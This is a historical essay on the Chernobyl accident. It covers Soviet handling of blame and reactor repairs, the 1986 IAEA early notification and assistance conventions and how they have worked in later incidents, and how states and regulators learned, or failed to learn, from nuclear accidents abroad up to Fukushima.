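The most telling of these is the 700-megawatt rule, which INSAG took from conversations with Soviet experts in the week after the Vienna meeting. But Shcherbina had told the Politburo in July that such a rule was "now" in place, which suggests that officials introduced it after the explosion.

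A Soviet commission that reported in 1991 found that investigators had known of several design defects by early June 1986, and that the government had left these defects out of its papers for the IAEA. INSAG, the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, wrote that its first report would have been different if the Soviet side had revealed the features of the control rods. Its revised report shifted most of the emphasis to the reactor's design and to poor safety practices throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, but still condemned the operators for changing the test plan on the spot.

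Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, thought that even INSAG-7 was unfair. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) disputed its technical account, including its claim that the cooling water had entered the core too close to boiling. In 1987 a court had sentenced him to ten years in prison, of which he served about three, so he had an obvious interest in the answer. But the state convicted him and put no designer on trial, which also shows how far it had kept to its explanation that the operators were to blame.

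Soviet leaders privately traced the accident to their own system but publicly blamed mainly the staff. A frank admission would have been expensive, because RBMKs made up about 40 per cent of the country's nuclear stations. The public version also suited the nuclear industry abroad. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, Western professionals endorsed the emphasis on human error while reassuring their own publics that their reactors were different.

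### Repairing the other reactors

A government that really blamed only the operators would have had little reason to rebuild its other reactors. But Soviet engineers made these changes, as officials described them to INSAG by 1992:

- They added up to 90 fixed neutron absorbers to each core and raised the share of fissile uranium in the fuel from 2 to 2.4 per cent to compensate. The water then absorbed a smaller share of the neutrons, so losing it sped up the reaction less.
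- They replaced the control rods with a design that left no column of water below the graphite, and cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12.
- They installed a separate emergency system of 24 rods that could stop the reaction in less than 2.5 seconds.
- They set a lower limit of 700 megawatts for steady operation and required two keys to bypass the emergency protection.

These measures lowered the reactors' economic performance. The 1991 commission pointed out that they fitted badly with the official story, which blamed only the staff. INSAG did not vouch for the details, repeatedly writing that it "has been told" of them. Still, the work went on for years at stations that had not had an accident, as it had in the United States after 1979. It corrected the faults that officials had played down in Vienna.

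The leadership was much more willing to condemn the reactors than to shut them down. In Chernyaev's notes, Gorbachev tells Meshkov that the evidence leads to only one conclusion, that these reactors should be banned. But when Shasharin proposed closing the oldest units at Leningrad, Kursk and Smolensk, which he thought nobody could make safe, Gorbachev called the idea not serious, since the country needed the electricity.

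Chernobyl's first two reactors were running again before the end of 1986, and the third, which shared a building with the destroyed reactor, restarted in December 1987. The last of the three closed in 2000. Lithuania closed its two RBMKs at Ignalina in 2004 and 2009 as a condition of joining the European Union. Russia was still running RBMKs in the 2020s.

The accident did not make Moscow doubt nuclear power as a whole. A CIA report that Savranskaya published estimated that the accident would delay only four or five of the 35 reactors planned for 1986 to 1990, since most were of a newer type. The agency also wrongly expected public opposition to have little effect. Protests in several republics stopped or delayed many projects in the late 1980s, and in 1990 the Ukrainian parliament halted new construction.

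### Glasnost and arms control

It is harder to say whether Chernobyl also changed how the country was governed, because Gorbachev was already promoting glasnost, a policy of greater openness in public life, when the reactor exploded. Twenty years later he called the accident a historic turning point and said it had done more than anything else to make free expression possible. Serhii Plokhy (2018) similarly argues in *Chernobyl* that Ukrainian anger over the accident and the secrecy around it fed the movement for independence.

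Savranskaya's documents support a more cautious view. She sees glasnost already influencing the July session, where officials disagreed and questioned the leadership unusually openly. If she is right, glasnost affected how the leaders discussed the accident, as well as being affected by it. The secrecy also continued long afterwards. On 22 August 1986, three days before the Vienna meeting opened, the Politburo's Chernobyl group considered secret advice to spread contaminated meat around the country and mix it with ten times as much clean meat in sausages and tinned meat.

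In November 1988 the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov was still complaining to Gorbachev that officials were obstructing a nuclear engineer's book about the accident. He thought it absurd that foreigners knew more about the accident than Soviet citizens did. The following year local party officials blocked an association of clean-up workers that wanted to check how the government spent the relief money. Yaroshinskaya got hold of the secret records only as the Soviet state was collapsing.

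The accident probably strengthened glasnost by showing that secrecy had misled the leaders themselves, and by giving citizens a grievance they could raise without attacking socialism. But Soviet investigators published a full account of the reactor's faults only after years of wider political freedom. An accident in a closed country may not produce that openness unless someone in power already wants it.

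Gorbachev also began pursuing arms control before the accident. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986. Matthew Evangelista (1999), in *Unarmed Forces*, credits much of the Soviet interest in a test ban to scientists who had worked with Western colleagues for years. Vladislav Zubok (2007), in *A Failed Empire*, gives Chernobyl more weight and treats it as a shock to Soviet leaders' thinking about security.

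The Politburo records contain some evidence for Zubok's view. Soon after the accident, Gorbachev told his colleagues that one or two more like it would be worse than a total nuclear war. At the July session the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, compared the accident to a weapon of mass destruction. He added that inspectors had found bad radiation conditions on submarines and that nuclear warheads were poorly stored. His remarks are a small sign that doubt was spreading from power stations to the military, where secrecy was strongest.

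But the accident also gave Gorbachev a new argument for nuclear arms control, which he was already pursuing. The Politburo's findings, published on 19 July, ended with an appeal to Washington to join the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing. The United States did not join, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. That December the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, the first to abolish a whole class of nuclear weapons. Chernobyl may have made Gorbachev more willing to sign it, but negotiations over those missiles had begun in 1981.

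## How did Chernobyl lead to two treaties in five months?

On the morning of 28 April 1986, a worker at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear station about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl, set off a radiation alarm with his shoes. Staff suspected a leak in their own plant until they found the same contamination on the ground outside. Swedish scientists used the wind direction and the mix of radioactive substances to place the source in the Soviet Union. When Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow, officials said they knew of no accident. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

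Other governments had therefore learned of the accident from their own instruments, and they had a grievance that nobody had after Three Mile Island.

### From Tokyo to Vienna

The leaders of seven large industrial democracies met in Tokyo in early May and criticised the Soviet government for withholding information. They also called for a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents, before the Soviet government had proposed a treaty itself.

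Gorbachev (1986), in *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению (Чернобыль)*, the television address of 14 May, made four proposals:

1. Create an international regime for the safe development of nuclear power, with prompt notification of accidents and arrangements for mutual help.
2. Hold a special conference in Vienna under the IAEA.
3. Give the IAEA a bigger role and more resources.
4. Involve United Nations bodies such as the World Health Organization.

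He spent more of the speech on the West's behaviour than on these proposals. He called the complaint about missing information contrived, and said that the Americans had taken months to tell the world about Three Mile Island. In fact, news agencies had reported that accident the same morning.

On the same day as Gorbachev's speech, the White House supported prompt reporting of accidents but objected to "unfounded charges" against the United States (Reagan Library, 1986). American diplomats in Moscow suggested in a cable that the Soviet offer of more resources for the IAEA could mean a significant change in policy towards the agency, including on its frozen budget (Reagan Library, *Gorbachev Speeches*, 1986).

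Soon afterwards Gorbachev wrote to the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix. In *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev*, he suggested putting the duties into "a special international convention or conventions" and was willing to start with a provisional system. He sent similar proposals to the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher (Gorbachev, 1986).

The IAEA's Board of Governors held a special session in May 1986 and called for government experts to draft two conventions urgently. Experts from 62 countries had both drafts ready by mid-August, according to *Multilateral conventions*, an article by Watanabe in the agency's bulletin. On 26 September, 94 delegations adopted the conventions by consensus in Vienna, and fifty states signed them at once, including the United States and the Soviet Union. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force on 27 October 1986. The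 assistance convention, which covers help between states in nuclear and radiological emergencies, followed on 26 February 1987.

Each convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, so reaching that point was less impressive than it sounds. The Soviet Union ratified both before the end of 1986, but the United States did not do so until September 1988.

### A half-written treaty

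Governments had been trying to write such rules for two decades. Four Nordic countries signed an agreement on mutual help in 1963, but IAEA members gave up on a worldwide version in 1967. The Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly Western states, describes this history in *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). After Three Mile Island, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a binding convention. IAEA members expected the negotiations to take a long time, so they decided to issue advice first.

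The result was two sets of guidelines, published in 1984 and 1985 as the agency's documents INFCIRC/310 and INFCIRC/321. The experts who prepared the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) came from 19 countries, including both superpowers. Much of their work reappeared in the early notification convention:

| | 1985 guidelines | 1986 convention |
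|---|---|---|
| Status | Advice for agreements between neighbouring states | Binding on all parties, however distant |
| What to report | A release that has crossed or might cross a border and could matter for radiological safety | Nearly the same |
| Details after an accident | Facility, nature and time of the accident, release, weather, monitoring results, protective measures | The same, plus the known or assumed cause and the predicted behaviour of the release |
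| Details before an accident | Plant characteristics, emergency plans, nearby population | Names of the authorities to contact |
| Joint preparation | Shared plans, exercises, monitoring teams that can cross borders | Left to separate agreements |
| Confidentiality | Recipients keep the information confidential | Recipients may use it freely unless the sender gave it in confidence |

The convention was stronger than the guidelines because it was binding, but it left out most of the preparation neighbours would need to do before an accident. This made it easier to negotiate, because states with no common border could hardly plan evacuations together and no government had to hand over details of its plants while they were running normally.

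In the IAEA's 1985 guidelines, governments had already agreed on what a state should report, but they had declined to make reporting compulsory. This weakens the claim that Chernobyl taught them that they needed such rules. The accident made them willing to sign a binding agreement. Soviet experts had helped to write the guidelines, yet when the accident happened fifteen months after their publication, the Soviet Union told nobody until it had little choice. When a reporter asked Blix what difference a convention would have made in April, he answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

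### What the early notification convention requires

The text has 17 articles, and the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces them in full. Article 1 sets four conditions for a duty to report:

- The accident involves a facility or activity of a state that belongs to the convention, or of people or companies under its control.
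- Radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape.
- The material has crossed an international border or may do so.
- The release could be of "radiological safety significance for another State".

The article covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", which includes reactors on warships. It also lists fuel plants, waste sites, nuclear transport, radioisotopes in medicine and industry, and radioactive power sources in spacecraft, but not nuclear weapons.

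Article 2 requires the state where the accident happened to notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith". The state must then promptly send them information that would help them limit the harm. Article 5 lists this information, but the state has to provide only what it has at the time.

The convention does not define "radiological safety significance" by a dose or a quantity, and it does not say who decides whether an accident meets the test. In practice, the government that had the accident decides first, and it may know too little or have reasons to say nothing. Boris Shcherbina, who had led the Soviet investigation, told the Vienna meeting that his government had been slow because it had not grasped the scale of the accident or realised that the contamination would leave the country. A government could offer the same excuses under the convention, at least until measurements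 in another country showed otherwise.

The Netherlands wanted a test that would have been harder to evade. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents*, it asked states to report voluntarily every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant. Neighbours can see an evacuation but not an official's estimate of where a cloud will drift. The Dutch proposal would have covered Three Mile Island, where the governor advised some people to leave. The convention probably would not have, since hardly any radiation left the site. The conference referred the proposal to the Board of Governors for later discussion.

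Article 3 allows states to report accidents that do not meet the test, and the five nuclear-weapon states used it to answer complaints about the exclusion of weapons. The lawyer Paul Szasz, in his note *International Atomic Energy Agency* (1986), describes their statements as promises to apply the convention voluntarily to all their nuclear activities. The Los Angeles Times reports a narrower promise, to disclose weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. Either way, the promises to report weapons accidents are political statements, and no government can take another to court over them.

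The other articles deal mainly with procedure:

- Article 4 requires the IAEA to pass on the notifications and information it receives. It does not give the agency a duty to investigate the accident or to publish its own assessment.
- Article 6 requires the notifying state to answer follow-up questions promptly, "as far as is reasonably practicable".
- Article 7 requires every party to have a contact point that is available at all times.
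- Article 8 lets a country without nuclear activities ask the IAEA to study a radiation monitoring system if it borders a nuclear state outside the convention.
- Articles 9 and 10 leave room for other agreements and preserve existing ones.
- Article 11 sends disputes to consultation and, after a year, to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. A state can opt out of both, as the Soviet Union and the United States did.
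- Articles 12 to 17 cover joining, applying the convention before ratification, amending it and leaving it, which takes a year's notice.

There are no penalties for concealing an accident. A state that does so risks its reputation and, unless it has opted out of such suits, a lawsuit that could not begin until long after the fallout had settled.

### The assistance convention

The assistance convention requires even less of states. A country with a nuclear emergency may ask any other party or the IAEA for help, whether or not the accident happened on its own territory. A state that receives a request must quickly decide whether it can help and say so, but it may refuse. Parties also tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could make available.

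Most of the detail concerns what happens once help arrives. The country that asked for it keeps overall control on its own territory, protects the helpers from arrest and lawsuits, returns borrowed equipment where possible and pays for any help that is not free. Without the legal protection, a government might hesitate to send its engineers into a contaminated plant, because a local court could later blame them for the damage. The IAEA's 1984 guidelines had already covered control, payment, liability and immunity.

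### What moved Moscow?

The dates do not fit well with one possible explanation, that Soviet leaders had lost confidence in their reactors and decided they needed help from abroad. Gorbachev proposed the notification system on 14 May, while saying it was too early to judge the causes, and the Politburo heard the case against the RBMK only on 3 July. He thus offered to accept obligations to other states, the last of the four steps, before his colleagues had traced the accident to their own system.

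His proposals did not become bolder after that meeting either. In his letter to Blix, he had suggested international verification, "where appropriate", of whether states were following the IAEA's safety advice. In September the government presented a fuller plan, *Programme for Establishing an International Regime* (IAEA, 1986), in which states would be "guided" by the advice and the agency would send experts at their request. Both documents describe many states as unable to deal with a major accident alone, but do not include the Soviet Union among them. Moscow had accepted help from a few American doctors and bought equipment abroad, but had not taken up Washington's official offer of assistance.

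Embarrassment over the delay explains the timing better. Gorbachev made the offer nine days after the Tokyo leaders' criticism, in a speech that answered it at length. Proposing a warning system let him present himself as the leader who wanted openness. In the same speech, he extended his moratorium on nuclear testing and invited President Reagan to a summit on a test ban.

The September programme was defensive too. It cited more than 150 accidents with radioactive leaks at power stations around the world, and mentioned the American, West German and British ones before it mentioned Chernobyl. It proposed making states liable for the effects of their accidents in other countries, but also for spreading untrue information or imposing unjustified restrictions in response. West European governments had lost hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly in contaminated food, and Moscow had refused to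 pay, arguing that the food restrictions were unnecessary. The Soviet proposal might have made those governments liable to Moscow for imposing the restrictions.

The treaties also required little of the Soviet Union. It did not have to alter a reactor, admit an inspector or pay compensation. It would judge for itself when an accident was serious enough to report, and its experts already knew most of the wording. Even its offer to report accidents involving nuclear tests committed it to little while its moratorium on testing lasted.

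Still, promising to report future serious accidents was a real concession from a government that had hidden earlier ones, even if the promise did not cover those. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste had exploded at Mayak, a plutonium complex in the Urals, and Soviet officials did not publicly acknowledge it until 1989. But embarrassment and how little the treaties required explain most of what happened in those five months, and lost confidence in the technology explains rather little. Soviet doubts about the reactors are clearer in the repairs made at home.

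The other governments were not admitting doubts about their own reactors either. Many delegations in Vienna valued the agreements as a way to restore public confidence in nuclear energy. In the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), Blix points out that nuclear power stations had run for about 4,000 reactor-years before Chernobyl without a known death from radiation. The West German minister, Walter Wallmann, said that the risks of nuclear power "had in fact been mastered and could be mastered". Austria's foreign minister, Peter Jankowitsch, disagreed and hoped that all countries would eventually give up nuclear power, but Austrians had already voted against it in 1978.

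A state can sign an accident treaty to protect its belief in its own technology. Voters frightened by another country's reactor may accept their own country's reactors more readily if they know they would get a warning of an accident abroad.

### Slower and weaker duties to prevent accidents

Some governments wanted far more in September 1986. Jankowitsch called for binding safety standards that IAEA specialists could verify, and Wallmann wanted the agency's safety advice to be mandatory and its review teams to visit regularly. Blix explained that no such rules existed because a reactor stays on one state's territory, whereas aircraft and ships share air and sea lanes and so obviously need common safety rules. Reactors also differ in type and location, which makes a common standard hard to write.

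Blix did get more money and more visits. The agency raised its safety budget from $6 million to $8 million a year and planned to increase its voluntary review missions from about three a year to about 12 in 1987 and 20 in 1988. In late 1988 a team visited the Soviet Union's Rovno station in Ukraine, which had no RBMKs.

The companies and ministries that ran the reactors went further than the treaties. Their executives met in Paris in 1987, and in May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. It does internationally what INPO had done in the United States since Three Mile Island, including having operators review one another's plants confidentially. Every operator of a commercial nuclear power station eventually joined.

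Moscow accepted visits by foreign engineers to Soviet control rooms before the Cold War was over, and those engineers could learn far more there than a foreign ministry would from an accident notice. Accepting the visits is better evidence of Soviet doubt than either of the 1986 conventions. But the visits create no obligation between states, because the members are operators and no government can complain to another when an operator ignores a review.

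Governments took eight years after Chernobyl to agree on a treaty about preventing accidents. The IAEA Bulletin (1994) traces the treaty to a 1991 international conference, which still mainly emphasised that each plant and national regulator should apply existing principles. By then Western governments were worried about the ageing Soviet-built reactors in Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union was about to dissolve. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996.

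The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Parties must have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, review the safety of existing plants, and prepare for emergencies. They must close any plant they cannot make safe, but may consider their energy needs and the social and economic effects when choosing the date. The preamble commits them to general principles rather than detailed standards and leaves responsibility for safety with each state.

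The convention relies on review meetings, held at least every three years, instead of inspections. Each government writes a report on its own plants, and the others read it and ask questions. A government with a poor record may face awkward questions, but the discussions are confidential and nobody can order it to close a reactor.

Governments agreed on reporting accidents faster than on preventing them because a duty to report requires almost nothing of a government until an accident happens, and most governments do not expect to have one. Preventing accidents costs money every year and may mean closing a plant that the country needs.

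### The conventions in use

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties: 132 states and four international organisations. Every country with a working nuclear power plant belongs. The newest member is Kyrgyzstan, where the convention took effect in October 2025. North Korea signed in 1986 and has since built reactors and tested nuclear weapons, but it is not on the list. The convention's page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database shows that Afghanistan also signed in September 1986 but never ratified. The assistance convention has slightly fewer members.

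Day to day, officials exchange more information than the two treaties require. The IAEA runs a 24-hour incident and emergency centre for radiation emergencies of any cause, and since 1989 a manual has set out how governments should contact the agency. Three later cases show what happens in a serious accident.

The first was Fukushima, the Japanese nuclear station where a tsunami cut off power and cooling on 11 March 2011. Japan informed the IAEA the same day, so it met the basic duty. Its later reports were often late or lacking in detail, and within a week the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo to ask for more. On 4 April the plant's owner began releasing thousands of tonnes of mildly contaminated water into the sea. Neighbouring governments were clearly told only at about the time the release began, and South Korea complained. The Japanese government later admitted it should have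 told them sooner. Japan had no wish to hide the accident, but its officials had little reliable information themselves, and the convention requires a state to share only the information it has.

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms in nuclear fuel. No state reported an accident. France's radiation safety institute placed the most likely source between the Volga and the Urals, and a large group of European scientists later concluded that the source was probably Mayak, the site of the 1957 explosion. Russia's state nuclear company denied that there had been an accident at any of its plants.

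Even if the scientists were right, Russia might not have broken the convention. The amounts that reached other countries were far too small to harm anyone, so Russia could argue that the release had no "radiological safety significance" for them. The danger may have been greater near the source, since the French institute estimated that a similar accident in France would have required measures to protect people for several kilometres around. The Dutch proposal would have covered that kind of accident.

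The convention was even less useful in August 2019, when an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five nuclear specialists. Radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Russian officials said the accident involved a rocket engine with a radioactive power source, while American officials said a crew had been recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the seabed. In the following days, several Russian stations in the global network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data, and Russia replied that sharing the data was voluntary.

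Article 1 could cover a small reactor or a radioactive power source, even in a weapon, but a country would have to report an accident only if it posed a significant risk to another country. Norway detected traces of radioactive iodine, but they were not dangerous to health and it could not link them to the explosion. On the narrower account of the 1986 pledge to report voluntarily, Russia did not need to report the accident either, as long as it judged that no neighbour was likely to be harmed.

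## Do states learn as much from an accident abroad as from one at home?

Most of the governments that signed the 1986 conventions had seen a reactor explode in another country, at Chernobyl, but few came to doubt their own reactors. Theories of how states learn predict this, and the nuclear record mostly fits them, although Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power after accidents abroad.

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Robert Jervis (1976) thought that leaders learn most from an event when they lived through it, when it came early in their adult life or career, when it had serious consequences for them or their country, and when they know few other events to compare it with. An accident abroad usually lacks at least two of these features. Jervis didn't think first-hand lessons were better, though. People notice what happened and pay less attention to why, so they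 often prepare for a repeat of the same disaster.

In *Crucible of Beliefs* (1996), Dan Reiter tested whether states learn mainly from their own experience by studying how small states chose between alliance and neutrality after the world wars. If they do, a state whose neutrality had kept it safe should stay neutral, and a state invaded while neutral should look for allies. Reiter found this pattern, and the level of outside threat made only a marginal difference. The Dutch, for example, watched Germany overrun neutral Belgium in 1914, but their own neutrality held, so they kept it until Germany invaded them in 1940. They joined NATO in 1949. However, states on an invasion route are both more likely to be invaded and more in need of allies, so the effects of experience and exposure are hard to separate.

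In *Distancing Through Differencing* (2006), Richard Cook and David Woods describe distancing, in which people dismiss someone else's accident by pointing to how their own case differs. They studied a chemical fire at a factory whose staff already knew of a similar fire at a sister plant abroad. The staff had focused on how the other plant and its workers differed from their own, and had seen little in that fire that applied to them. Distancing is hard to argue with because no two accidents are the same and many of the differences are real.

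Studies of companies have more data than studies of states. In *Failing to Learn?*, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) followed organisations that launch rockets into orbit from the start of the space age to the early 2000s, and estimated how each one's record affected its later launches. Failures improved performance more than successes did, and knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. This supports the claim that organisations learn from failure, but it doesn't settle whether they learn more from their own failures or from those of others.

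Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin (2007) came closer to that question in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*. They used the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001, and compared each railroad's accident rate with the rate it could be expected to target. A railroad close to its target learned mainly from its own operations and wrecks. As it moved away from the target in either direction, it learned less from its own experience and more from other railroads. If states behave the same way, a government whose safety record is close to its target will learn little from an accident abroad. But railroads share equipment, engineers and a regulator, and rival states may share none of these.

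### The Soviet Union and Three Mile Island

Soviet officials had political reasons to treat Three Mile Island as a foreign problem. *The Soviet Syndrome*, a December 1979 article by Karatnycky and Motyl, reports that the government newspaper *Izvestia* gave the accident about 40 words. Six days later a national television programme, apparently Soviet, blamed it on "power monopolies whose main goal is profit".

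The best-known Soviet comment on Three Mile Island came from Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Academy of Sciences and a leading promoter of the RBMK reactor. In the Sakharov Foundation's *The Myths of Yablokov*, the Harvard physicist Richard Wilson and a Russian colleague recall *Izvestia* quoting him as saying that such an accident could happen only in a capitalist country, where profits came before safety. They are probably recalling a piece by Aleksandrov on page 2 of *Izvestia* for 11 April 1979, which DeBardeleben (1985) cites in *Esoteric Policy Debate*, a study of Soviet and East German discussions of nuclear safety. But they were writing more than fifteen years later, so the famous wording may be sharper than the original.

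Wilson was lecturing in the Soviet Union that week. He told his hosts that the statement was political and that no scientist or engineer should believe it. He also predicted a really bad accident within ten years if the Soviet attitude to safety did not change, and a reactor at Chernobyl exploded seven years later.

Some of the people who ran the Soviet nuclear programme seem to have believed that a large accident could not happen. Campbell (1980), in *Soviet Energy Technologies*, judged that Soviet nuclear planners knew the Western literature and used economic models as well as anyone in the West, but showed "a surprising lack of concern about safety" while planning very large plants of new design close to cities. A later article in Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, says that people in the industry had taken the absence of a large accident as proof that one was impossible in principle.

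Three Mile Island began with a loss of cooling water, but it doesn't seem to have unsettled Soviet officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Rated Damaged Plant Among Safest* quotes the IAEA's June 1983 bulletin as calling a serious accident of that kind "practically impossible" in a reactor like Chernobyl's. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet view* reported that in 1982 Aleksandrov was still urging a worldwide drive for nuclear power as a safe answer to the energy crisis.

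Secrecy about accidents at home made it easier to dismiss accidents abroad. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's 'Three Mile Island'?* described an underground account of a fire at a Soviet reactor about three months before the Three Mile Island accident, but the newspaper could not confirm it. The fire was probably the one at the Beloyarsk station in the Urals on New Year's Eve 1978, which is now well documented. Soviet citizens who never heard about Beloyarsk had little reason to question the claim that nuclear accidents were a problem of capitalism.

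Some evidence suggests that the Soviet Union did learn from the American accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Julius Goodman, a physicist who had worked on reactor safety in the Soviet Union before emigrating, told the Los Angeles Times that the accident persuaded the Soviet authorities to put containments around new reactors from 1980. Marples (1986) gives a similar account in *Chernobyl and Nuclear Power in the USSR*. In 1976 Andranik Petrosyants, head of the state committee for atomic energy, told an American official that containments were unnecessary and that his country would build them only for foreign customers who wanted them. After 1979 Soviet engineers built them around pressurised-water reactors, the type used at Three Mile Island, while the RBMKs kept a relatively thin shell.

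The Soviet decision to build large reactors with full containments seems to have come before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The first such reactor started up at Novovoronezh in 1980, but its builders had begun work in the mid-1970s. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *The VVER-1000*, Soviet engineers developed the design between 1975 and 1985 to meet a new Soviet standard that borrowed from foreign practice. The accident may have strengthened the case for containments or spread them faster. The laboratory also found that these reactors lacked the on-site emergency support centres that American and many other Western plants added after 1979, and that their emergency procedures fell far short of Western ones. The Soviet industry had adopted containments without the organisational changes that American investigators thought mattered most.

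By July 1983, buildings were sinking at Atommash, a huge Soviet reactor factory in Volgodonsk, because its planners had misjudged the ground. The Politburo punished senior officials, and on the day a party secretary addressed a meeting in the city, Moscow announced a state committee to supervise safety in the nuclear industry. Marples notes that officials gave little explanation for the timing. But a construction scandal at home, with no release of radiation, seems to have led the government to create a regulator within weeks, whereas the meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States had not done so in four years. The committee's chairman came from the ministry that oversaw reactor design, which limited the committee's independence.

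Even an accident at home may not persuade the people most committed to a technology. In a 1990 interview with the magazine Ogonek, Aleksandrov blamed Chernobyl on a monstrous experiment he had known nothing about, and said that rejecting nuclear power was just as ignorant.

### Western and East European readings of Chernobyl

Western governments had better grounds for distancing themselves from Chernobyl, because most of their reactors could not have failed in the same way. But many people drew a broader conclusion about national competence. In *Innovation and Conservatism in the New Soviet Leadership*, an interviewer told the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev (1986) in May 1986 that Western officials and newspapers were implying that everything was "entirely different over there". In *It Can Happen Here*, the Harvard student columnist Jennifer Oconnor attacked the same attitude, pointing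 out that the NRC had still not made some of the improvements it had promised after Three Mile Island, and that the United States had its own graphite reactor without a containment.

She meant the N Reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, which made plutonium for weapons and steam for electricity. It differed from the RBMK in important ways, including how it behaved when it lost water, but it was similar enough to worry officials. The Department of Energy shut it down in January 1987 for safety improvements. It never restarted, partly because the government needed less plutonium.

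In 1989 the NRC concluded in *Implications of the Accident at Chernobyl for Safety Regulation of Commercial Nuclear Power Plants in the United States* (NUREG-1251) that its rules for commercial plants needed no immediate change, because American designs, containments and operating controls already protected plants against a similar combination of lapses. It marked some matters for further study, including sudden surges in power, accidents at low power, operator training and emergency planning.

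That was a reasonable answer to whether an American plant could explode in the same way, but the NRC was relying on the incomplete Soviet account of 1986. INSAG's 1992 revision emphasized known faults that nobody had explained to the operators. American regulators had less reason to dismiss this version, because the warning from Davis-Besse had similarly failed to reach the crew at Three Mile Island.

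Several West European governments changed more than Washington did. In June 1986 West Germany created a federal environment ministry responsible for nuclear safety. Its first minister was Walter Wallmann, who sounded confident in Vienna that September. German utilities then fitted their reactors with filtered vents, which let operators release pressure from the containment while trapping most of the radioactive material. Sweden had begun fitting such vents after Three Mile Island, and France also adopted them. Engineers in these countries used lessons from foreign accidents to prepare for a meltdown in reactors they still considered safe.

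Italian voters went further and in November 1987 approved referendums directed against nuclear power. The government closed the country's last reactors by 1990. None of them was an RBMK, but the technical differences that reassured engineers had little effect on voters.

Governments allied to Moscow had to reassure their own citizens about Soviet-designed reactors without insulting the designer. Marples describes how they managed it:

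- Hungary said that its Paks station was safer than Chernobyl because it had a containment and two separate water circuits. Western engineers would not have called the Paks structure a full containment.
- A leading Bulgarian nuclear official cited the Kozloduy station's survival of an earthquake in 1977.
- Poland reviewed the design of the plant it was building at Żarnowiec, after protests and a letter from five prominent scientists, but insisted that it already met world standards.
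- Yugoslavia, which did not belong to the Soviet economic bloc, postponed a plant at Prevlaka indefinitely. An official there said that its fate "was decided in Kiev".

In May 1986, the month after the Chernobyl accident, the members of the Soviet bloc agreed to keep to their nuclear building plans. Poland abandoned its Żarnowiec nuclear plant in 1990, after the fall of its communist government.

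Petrosyants (1986) wrote in *The Soviet Union and the development of nuclear power*, an article in the IAEA's bulletin, that Chernobyl would have no effect on the Soviet nuclear programme. He blamed the plant's staff and listed six earlier accidents in Britain and the United States. He thought Western Europe, Japan and the United States would probably take a similar attitude.

### What Japan learned before 2011

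Petrosyants was right about Japan. After Three Mile Island, its Nuclear Safety Commission drew up a list of 52 lessons, and utilities improved training, procedures and instruments. After Chernobyl, the Commission reported in 1987 that Japan's safety rules needed no immediate change, and the NRC reached much the same conclusion about American rules two years later. In 1992 the Commission encouraged utilities to prepare for a meltdown but left the work to them. It considered a meltdown so unlikely as to be unrealistic from an engineering point of view.

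Under Japan's 1990 design guide, utilities did not have to plan for a long loss of all power, on the assumption that someone would soon repair the power lines or start the emergency generators. Both assumptions failed at Fukushima Daiichi.

Japan also had an accident at home in September 1999, when workers at a uranium plant in Tokaimura put too much enriched uranium in a tank and set off a chain reaction that killed two of them. Parliament passed a law on nuclear emergencies within three months, and the government built emergency centres near nuclear sites. But the workers had been following an illegal shortcut approved by their company, and the plant made fuel rather than electricity, so officials could treat the accident as separate from how utilities ran power reactors.

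The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) learned a narrow but useful lesson from an earthquake at home. In July 2007 an earthquake shook its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear station harder than the designers had allowed for and damaged the office building. In response, TEPCO built earthquake-resistant emergency buildings at its stations. The one at Fukushima Daiichi opened in July 2010, and eight months later managers directed the response to the meltdowns from inside it. But TEPCO had prepared only for the kind of disaster it had just experienced and left its tsunami defences as they were, which fits the pattern Jervis described.

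### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the power lines to Fukushima Daiichi, and the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the site, which was prepared for about 6 metres. It flooded most of the generators and the electrical equipment, and the cores of three reactors melted over the next few days. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel blew apart three reactor buildings. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The reactors released roughly a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. Doctors attributed no early deaths to radiation, but more than 2,000 people, most of them elderly, died from the strain of evacuation and displacement.

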